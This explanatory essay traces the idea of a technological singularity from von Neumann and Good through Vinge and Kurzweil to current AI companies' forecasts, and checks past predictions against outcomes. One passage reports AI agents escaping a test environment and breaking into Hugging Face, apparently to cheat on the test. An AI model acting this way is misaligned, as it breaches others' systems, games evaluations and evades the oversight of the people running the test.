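# Will AI and Nanotechnology Bring a Technological Singularity, and How Far Off Is It?

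## What a technological singularity is and what would count as reaching it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which intelligence greater than human drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. Most versions start from artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can invent, they can invent better machines, and the speed of human thought no longer limits progress. Many versions also include nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule. Nobody has shown that such a point will come. Those who expect it have predicted dates from before 2000 to the middle of this century, and many scientists don't expect it at all. Gordon Moore doubted it, although believers often cite Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

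### Where the idea came from

The word goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded the remark in an obituary tribute, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). One of their conversations, he wrote, had turned on the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. That single sentence is all there is. It stands between a worry of von Neumann's that people might lose interest in abstract science and a paragraph on his sense of humour, and Ulam neither dated the talk nor made clear which of the two men chose the word. (In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to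 every possible value, so the phrase may have been partly a technical joke.)

Von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind. In his 1955 Fortune essay, *Can we survive technology*, he attributed the coming crisis to the size of the planet, arguing that the industrial revolution had always had new territory to spread into and was now running out of it.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), lists a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and, at some stage, to take control. The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, sketched a mechanism for this in 1959 and set it out fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person,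 however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

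Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his guess that the machine would probably consist of vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, applied von Neumann's word to Good's mechanism. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in the interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003) that he first used the term this way on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983, and the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the key passage. In it, Vinge compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.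 He complained that this prospect already made science fiction harder to write, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, spread the idea. It described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with minds better than ours, or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. Vinge thought the routes combining people and machines, which he called intelligence amplification, were very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people.

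Vinge based his timing on computer hardware, whose progress had followed a steady curve for decades. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that the event was thirty years away, so Vinge gave calendar dates and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes added to the essay in 2003 and included in the reprint *Technological Singularity*, he still found that range reasonable. It ends in a little over four years. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he extended growth curves in several technologies to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

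### Three ideas under one word

Writers use "singularity" to mean at least three different things, and a person can believe in any one of them without believing in the other two.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Exponential growth never reaches one, because something that doubles every two years is still finite on every future date. A quantity that grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed later date, becomes infinite at T. Nobody seriously expects computing power or economic output to become infinite, so the practical claim is that growth will become extremely fast before something stops it.

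The black-hole comparison is about what people can know. An observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, and Vinge told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is likewise "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. An event horizon is also a point of no return, and some people use the image in that sense. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Elon Musk's statement in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon, and the claim four months later by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that we were already past it. Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, reads this as a claim that AI can now improve itself without people, and he does not believe it.

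Good's intelligence explosion is a causal process that does not require infinite growth or an unforeseeable future. Intelligence could level off at some high plateau, and people might foresee a fair amount of what life would be like then. Kurzweil, for example, describes life after 2045 in detail, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that the world after the singularity is unknowable.

*Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies by Damien Broderick, David Brin and others, contains a sharp attack on the horizon idea. One contributor separated verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability, and asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He thought it unfortunate that anyone had built unpredictability into the definition. Taken strictly, it makes knowledge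 of the later world impossible, so nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. He believed some things could be predicted, for instance that superintelligent machines would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that their values would probably be the ones their makers gave them. Those examples are debatable, but the objection seems right, and "too fast for people to foresee or control" is better read as a matter of degree.

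### Where nanotechnology fits

None of Vinge's four routes involves nanotechnology. He knew and praised the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the subject famous, but for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Every earlier invention left people to decide what to make next and work out how. Even a machine that could build anything would still need a human designer. A mind better than ours would change who does the inventing in every field at once.

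The same contributor to the *Comments* expected molecular manufacturing without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by present standards, but no singularity. Designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be an enormous job, and it would presumably take several years before the new factories made most goods. He thought superintelligence without molecular manufacturing could still bring a singularity, though not some of the wilder outcomes, such as the Earth being turned into a giant computer within days. He also believed that either technology would lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence could design the nanomachines, and nanomachines could build computers more powerful than a brain, on which researchers could run learning programs or copies of human minds. If he was right about that, it matters less which technology arrives first, but his argument depends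 heavily on his hunch that enough hardware would yield AI within a few years.

Many people use the word more loosely. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines it first as the point at which innovation "radically transforms society", and only then mentions machines that outpace human intelligence. In a 1989 story that the dictionary quotes, it is the time when change comes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which is close to von Neumann's remark. According to Broderick, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg found a version in which the singularity is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress starts to slow down. A world of cheap molecular factories would qualify under the loose definition but not under Vinge's. The stricter sense is more useful, because almost any great invention since the steam engine could pass the looser test.

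A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a handful of atoms. Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means building objects by placing atoms or small molecules at chosen positions. Its advanced form would include assemblers, which nobody has built. Drexler used the term for tiny general-purpose machines that could put together a very wide range of structures, including more assemblers.

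A thriving nanotechnology industry is weak evidence that assemblers are on the way, because manufacturers make today's products without positioning individual atoms. Sunscreens contain mineral particles less than a tenth of a micrometre across, and some vaccines are delivered in fatty particles of about that size, but chemists make both in bulk by mixing and reacting ingredients. Chip makers come closer because they control the pattern, but they do it by projecting light through masks and then etching, which shapes billions of atoms at a time. The "2 nanometres" in the name of a recent chip process is a label for a generation of technology, and neighbouring transistors on such a chip are still tens of nanometres apart.

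### Which threshold does a date refer to?

Forecasts in this field usually concern one of three events, and the singularity itself is a fourth.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over how many tasks it must match, which people it is compared with, and whether physical work is included, and each choice changes the date at which AGI would count as reached.

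Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help. It is the minimum that Good's mechanism requires, because although he described a machine better than everyone at everything, his argument uses only its ability to design machines. AI research is fairly narrow, so a system might master it before reaching AGI, while still failing at much of what a lawyer or a teacher does. AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests new algorithms, has improved the training of the language model on which it runs. Klainerman accepts this as progress on a component, under human direction, but denies that it comes close to a process that keeps itself going. Someone could therefore accept every reported success of this kind and still consistently hold that nobody has crossed the threshold.

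Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in almost every field. Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which think like a person but much faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which think in qualitatively better ways. He doubted that speed alone could turn the first kind into the second, since a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. A forecaster who means the weak kind could reasonably give a much earlier date than one who means the strong kind.

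People also disagree about how long it takes to get from one threshold to the next. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 may therefore disagree by decades about when the singularity will follow. Published dates also refer to different events. Good's missed date was for superintelligence, Vinge's window is for the first greater-than-human intelligence, and Kurzweil's two dates, sixteen years apart, are for two separate events. Newspapers constantly present these as rival predictions of "the singularity". In July 2026, Altman declared that the singularity was under way and added that it was all one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which leaves it unclear what observation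 could have proved him wrong.

Vinge expected that, on the way to a singularity, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and ideas would spread ever faster. Both would also happen under rapid but ordinary progress, so they are weak evidence. His signs of failure are more useful. If he was wrong, either hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design, or there would be plenty of computing power but no one able to organise it into a mind. In 2003 he called the second possibility the strongest argument against his thesis. He proposed a half-serious law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do.

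### Where the views part

Kurzweil and his followers expect computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to advance together along long-established trends and bring about the singularity by about 2045. Others expect self-improving AI within years, and expect it to then develop the other technologies, including nanotechnology, far sooner than Kurzweil does. Sceptics think the singularity is distant or will never happen.

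Disagreement about the singularity comes down to four questions. The first is whether each AI system can speed up the making of the next, or whether research problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. The second is whether growth in chips, electric power, data and money will stall before a singularity. The third is whether anyone can build molecular nanotechnology at all, and how much a superintelligence would shorten the laboratory work. The fourth is how soon we could understand the mind well enough to engineer one, and whether AI needs that understanding.

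## The case that converging technologies bring it by 2045

Kurzweil bases his case on growth curves, above all the falling price of computing, and on the claim that biology, nanotechnology and AI now follow those curves together. He set it out in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) and updated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024). He attached numbers and dates to almost every claim, so readers can now check many of them.

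### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters wrongly expect the next twenty years to bring roughly as much change as the last twenty. The mistake is easy to make because any exponential curve looks straight over a short stretch. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, and on that basis he expected the twenty-first century to produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

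A Nobel laureate on a panel with him had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted the figure as a measure of the work still to do, and replied that with the rate doubling each decade people would get through it in 25 calendar years. (He reaches 25 by crediting each decade with the speed it attains at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the answer is about 30.)

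In what Ray Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, people use the best products of one stage of technology to make the next. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. He also describes an economic feedback loop, in which people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper, and firms then spend more on improving it.

In his mathematical model, V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and he calls the result double exponential growth. (His printed solution for this case is wrong, since it simplifies to an exponent that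 rises with the square of time, but his equations do give double exponential growth.) The model's weak point is its assumption that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries need more computing as the easy ones run out, growth can become slower than exponential.

### Five methods of computing and a sixth

Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century to show that the pattern is older than the microchip. They used five technologies: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, yet the machines fall close to a single curve. On that curve, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by 2001.

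Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near its physical limits. Kurzweil claims that whenever one method nears its limit, another takes over, so that the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. By 2001 he counted at least four of these handovers. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

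Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would get much cheaper, though he expected nanotubes to make this possible. By his figures, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when his 2005 book appeared. Engineers still print integrated circuits on silicon, and much of the gain came from chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once.

The acceleration Kurzweil predicted in computing per dollar has not shown up either. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink, but his 2024 book gives about sixteen months. He also reports a 2.8-billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, an average doubling time of eighteen months. The growth looks like an ordinary exponential that has sped up slightly, if at all.

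### How the three revolutions are meant to reinforce each other

The 2005 book groups the coming changes into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where robotics mostly means AI. Kurzweil had already argued that the singularity would come from many technologies speeding each other up, not from computing alone.

Cheaper computing makes it cheaper to read genomes and scan brains. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of more than 30,000 between the two books, faster than the cost of computing. Engineers also keep making devices smaller, by a factor of 5.6 in length per decade as Kurzweil measured it in 2001. At that pace a device one millimetre across would shrink to the width of a red blood cell in about 28 years, which fits his forecast of working nanorobots by around 2030.

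Billions of microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up, and engineers would use the recordings to write the software of an artificial mind. Robots that stayed in the brain would link it to outside computers. Nanotechnology would also supply the circuits for the next generation of computers.

Kurzweil's singularity, unlike Vinge's, depends on nanotechnology. In 2024 he defined it as the point at which we merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to our own brains, and he expected nanotechnology to make this possible. Whether anyone can build the necessary nanorobots is disputed. If nobody can, the merger would need another link between the brain and the cloud that carries as much information.

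The plan for writing the software has already changed. In 2005 Kurzweil expected brain scanning to yield effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later disputed his view of how fast brain science moves. Developers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, without knowing much about how brains work. Kurzweil now considers it an advantage that such networks solve problems their makers do not understand. His date for human-level AI may still prove right, but for a different reason than the one he gave in 2005.

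### The dates and the size of the gain

| | 2001 essay | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar doubles | every year, and speeding up | about every year, and speeding up | about every sixteen months |
| Human-level AI | a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 around 2023 | passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s | passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Nanotechnology | nanorobots that scan brains by about 2030 | machines that make almost any product in the 2020s | brains connected to the cloud in the 2030s |
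| Gain in human intelligence | a trillionfold, without a firm date | a billionfold by 2045 | many millions-fold by 2045 |

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass it by 2029, under rules he describes as much harder than the usual ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him making a stronger claim, that by the same year an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include many abilities that a conversation can't test.

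*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He estimates that one human brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all living human brains together 10²⁶. He projects that a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. At that price, a trillion dollars' worth of new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil judged this a profound enough change to date the Singularity to 2045.

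The curve alone does not determine the date 2045. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, and where it looks steep depends on the scale of the graph. The date also depends on a threshold, which AI Impacts describes as a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. Someone who thinks a thousandfold would be enough gets an earlier date from the same curve.

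Kurzweil's promised gain has shrunk from a trillionfold to a billionfold to a millionfold, though the figures do not all measure the same thing. The billion in that calculation compares one year's new machines with everyone's brains, while the 2024 figure compares one extended mind with one natural mind. He has also used the billion in the second sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising that "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. On that reading, he has cut the promised gain by a factor of hundreds without changing the 2045 date.

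### What a millionfold gain would take

A millionfold gain in twenty years takes twenty doublings, or one a year (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Cheaper hardware by itself, at a doubling every sixteen months, gives only fifteen doublings in that time, a gain of about 33,000-fold (2¹⁵ is 32,768). That is about 1/32 of the gain needed.

More money could fill that gap, since spending that grows by 19 per cent a year multiplies by 32 in twenty years. Better software could also fill it if programmers halved the computing needed for a given result every four years. Kurzweil multiplies the software gain by the hardware gain in this way in a talk reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of his recent statements. AI developers have lately cut their computing needs much faster than that, so the arithmetic favors his case for a millionfold gain.

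The case is much weaker for a billionfold increase, which would take thirty doublings in twenty years, or one every eight months. Software and spending would have to contribute a 33,000-fold gain on top of an equal gain from hardware.

The same slowdown affects the original calculation. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a Letters from Prometheus newsletter essay critical of the forecasts, Kurzweil's own data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had forecast a thousand dollars would buy by then. The size of the miss depends partly on what is counted, because the 2001 forecast used the simple operations of neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. If computing power per thousand dollars doubles every sixteen months from 10¹⁴ in 2023, it will reach about 10¹⁹ in 2045. A trillion dollars would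 then buy about a hundred times the capacity of all human brains, and the billionfold threshold would not be reached until the mid-2070s unless software or spending made up the difference.

All of this concerns computing, and its effect on intelligence is harder to quantify. Under Vinge's half-serious logarithmic law, each tenfold gain in hardware would improve software by the same amount, so a millionfold gain would bring only six such improvements. A data centre also doesn't make its owner a million times more intelligent unless some connection can carry the results into the owner's thinking. Kurzweil's figure depends on both problems being solved.

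### How his forecasts have done

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own earlier forecasts. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which gives the 86 per cent success rate that his admirers often quote. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that independent estimates are much lower.

The best-known independent assessments come from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who asked volunteers to grade forecasts from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their verdicts on the forecasts for 2009 split roughly evenly between right and wrong. For 2019, Armstrong broke the text into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated about a quarter of them true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false.

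Much of the gap between the scores of 86 per cent and 50 per cent comes from how judges treat near misses. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. A generous judge can point to the computers built into phones and cars by then, but one who asks whether people wore such glasses in 2009 has to mark the forecast false.

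Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have been more accurate. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2010, and one did so in 2012 or 2013. His best forecast may be that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date he has held to since 1999. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts collectively expected this around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. That shift is evidence of good judgement, although the forecast can't be confirmed yet.

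Kurzweil's record on nanotechnology is poor. His 2001 essay implied that the self-replicating machines he discussed with the Nobel laureate would arrive by 2026, 25 years later, and nobody has built them. He told the same story in 2005, again with a 25-year forecast, which moved the date to about 2030. He also expected nanotechnology factories to turn cheap raw materials into almost any physical product during the 2020s. With a little over three years of the decade left, no such factory exists even as a prototype.

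Kurzweil's medical forecasts are more mixed. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs, which would block a gene controlling fat storage, would arrive in five to ten years. Effective weight-loss drugs reached a mass market only in the 2020s, and they work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's date was too early and he had the wrong mechanism, but he came much closer than Watson to predicting when an effective drug would arrive.

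Kurzweil has since made a bolder medical claim, which can't be tested yet. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says that people who look after their health will reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, when medicine will add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. He puts the present gain at up to four months a year. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by only about two years between 2000 and 2024, or roughly a month a year, though Kurzweil's claim is about the minority who look after their health.

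### Does a trend in computing carry over?

Kurzweil also applied his law to the economy, which provides its clearest test outside computing. In the 2001 essay he denied that the growth of the 1990s had been a bubble, expected future recessions to be shallow and short, and wrote that the underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. Two doublings would raise growth from 3.5 per cent a year, which he took as the official speed limit, to 14 per cent by 2021. American growth has averaged about 2 per cent. By 2005 he conceded that share prices in the late 1990s had run far ahead of any reasonable expectation, but he still held to the law.

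Part of the reason for such failures is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that one commenter raised in the discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Suppose computers can do nine-tenths of a job instantly. The remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole job goes only ten times faster, however good the computers become. Sequencing a genome has become more than 30,000 times cheaper, while the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has risen perhaps two- or threefold since 2005, because researchers running a clinical trial still have to wait to see whether the patients get better. Airliners cruise no faster than they did in 1960, because air resistance and the price of fuel limit their speed.

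Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of key events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales, and the points form a fairly straight line running down towards the present. Expecting the complaint that he had picked the events to suit him, he combined fifteen lists by other people, which gave the same line. But modern people compiled all fifteen lists, and they remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian making such a chart in 1900 would probably have found that history was speeding up towards 1900.

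The standard objection is that exponential growth ends, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that a technology builds on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity, which do not run out as food does. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but calculates that we will not approach those limits this century. This is a fair answer about the physical limits, but it does less to show that a new method will be ready each time an old one fails. For that, he relies on the few times this has happened in the history of computing.

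He also argues that errors in his estimates hardly matter. He wrote in 2001 that if the brain is a thousand times more complex than he assumed, computers will match it only about 9 years later, and if it is a million times more complex, 17 years later. He calculated those delays by assuming that growth keeps accelerating. With a steady doubling every sixteen months, the delays would be about 13 and 27 years, and the longer one would push a 2045 date past 2070.

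Kurzweil has never claimed that anything will become literally infinite, though critics often read him that way. In 2001 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite but extraordinarily large, and in 2024 he called the singularity a metaphor for a change that we cannot grasp with our present intelligence. He expects people to keep up with that change because he thinks that by then they will have merged with the machines driving it.

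## The case that AI arrives within years and then speeds up everything else

Where Kurzweil expects several technologies to mature together, several heads of AI companies expect AI to come first and then to develop the rest. This is Good's intelligence explosion with a prediction about laboratories and factories attached. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and engineers.
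2. Each system helps to build a better one, so AI improves faster than people alone could improve it.
3. Within a few years this yields AI that outdoes the best people in most fields and runs in huge numbers of copies.
4. Those copies do decades of biology and engineering in a few years.

Sam Altman accepts every step of this argument and believes the process has begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in detail that AI will take over AI research and estimates the odds, but he thinks what follows is nearly impossible to forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepts every step and has written the fullest account of how fast biology could then advance.

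### The dates they give

Clark and Amodei give dates for different events. Clark's are for a leading AI model training its own successor with no person involved, which he discusses in *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. Amodei's are mostly for what he calls powerful AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. It would run in millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would be close to superintelligence and well beyond what most definitions of AGI require.

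*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites dates from two other company heads, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Semafor reported Amodei's estimate of January 2026, and his latest date comes from his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

| Who, and when | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | powerful AI | possibly as early as 2026 |
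| Altman, 2025 | an automated AI researcher | by 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | an automated AI researcher | in a few years |
| Amodei, January 2026 | powerful AI | possibly in two years |
| Clark, May 2026 | a leading model that trains its own successor | 30 per cent for 2027, about 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI able to cure most major diseases | in 5 to 10 years |

A September 2026 paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others is more cautious. It says only that some tentative extrapolations suggest mid-2028 for automating research projects that take months.

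Amodei seems to have moved his forecast for medicine earlier. In 2024 he allowed 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived, which would mean 2033 to 2038 if it came in early 2028, as his January estimate allows. His September statement, counted from the day he made it, means 2031 to 2036.

### Can AI take over AI research?

Clark bases his estimate on how AI researchers spend their time. Mostly they take a working system, make it larger or train it on more data, fix what breaks, and repeat. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Clark thinks AI can already do much of the routine work, so even a fairly uncreative system could improve itself, though more slowly than an inventive one.

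He supports this with test results. In one test, AI agents receive the code behind a published paper and have to get it running and answer questions about its output. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Anthropic also asks each of its new models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. People are still better at the harder job of refining small language models to improve their test results. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent on this task in April 2026, while the specialists who had prepared the same models for release scored 51 per cent.

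A computer can score all of these tasks automatically, so they are the kind AI learns fastest. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin warns against reading too much into such results. Developers can train a model to code by letting it try thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that work. They can't easily do that for deciding which research direction deserves a year of effort. As AI takes over the coding, coding becomes a smaller part of the staff's work, and Wiblin thinks some of the messier work could lag behind by many years.

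He makes a similar point about the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's rule of thumb is that at this length the AI always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group, so a company that dismissed its engineers would have nobody to do the tasks the AI never completes.

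Clark's main doubt is about AI's creativity, which is why he gives 2027 only 30 per cent. He cites mathematicians who tried a Google model on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the team thought one of them mildly interesting. Stronger evidence of AI's mathematical ability has appeared since he wrote. According to Klainerman, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that as many as 10,000 AI agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but he doesn't think they show that AI can invent new theories. Clark had already acknowledged that mathematics might be unusually suited to AI.

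Clark's forecast can be checked at the end of 2028. If no model has trained its own successor by then, he says, the current approach to AI probably has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

### Altman's gentle version

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had already begun. His evidence was that researchers use AI tools to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two loops outside the laboratory. In one, AI earns money, which pays for more data centres, which run better AI. In the other, companies build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots could then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chip plants.

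He wrote that progress would obviously be very different if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. The only figure he gave was that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. That is their own impression, and doing a decade's work in a year would take a tenfold increase. He did not estimate how long a population of robots would take to double. He still thought that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, while most people went on living much as they do now.

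Sam Altman's prediction that 2026 would probably bring systems that find new insights looks right given this year's results in mathematics. There is less evidence for his statement in July 2026 that the singularity is here. That month, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026) that this fell short of a singularity because the agents were still trying to finish a task that people had set them, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

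### What would limit a very capable intelligence

Amodei rejects the idea that a superior mind would transform the world within days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean. He also rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add little because data or society limits all progress. His approach comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Similarly, he asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and he names five things that could limit progress once intelligence was plentiful.

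- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and building hardware takes time. Many experiments also have to come one after another, because each depends on the result of the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.
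- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny errors grow exponentially. An enormous increase in computing power therefore extends a forecast only slightly.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fears slow down technologies that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

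He thinks most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help to reform clinical trials. Only the laws of physics stay fixed. So he expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and then find ways around many of them.

In 2024 he applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He thought it would probably happen but matter less than people might imagine, because the gains would soon run into the other limits. His tone had changed by September 2026, when he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. The two views are consistent, since AI research mostly needs computers while medicine needs patients.

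### How he gets from there to a tenfold speed-up

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, describes the speed-up in most detail for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, the messenger RNA used in Covid vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He believes a large supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

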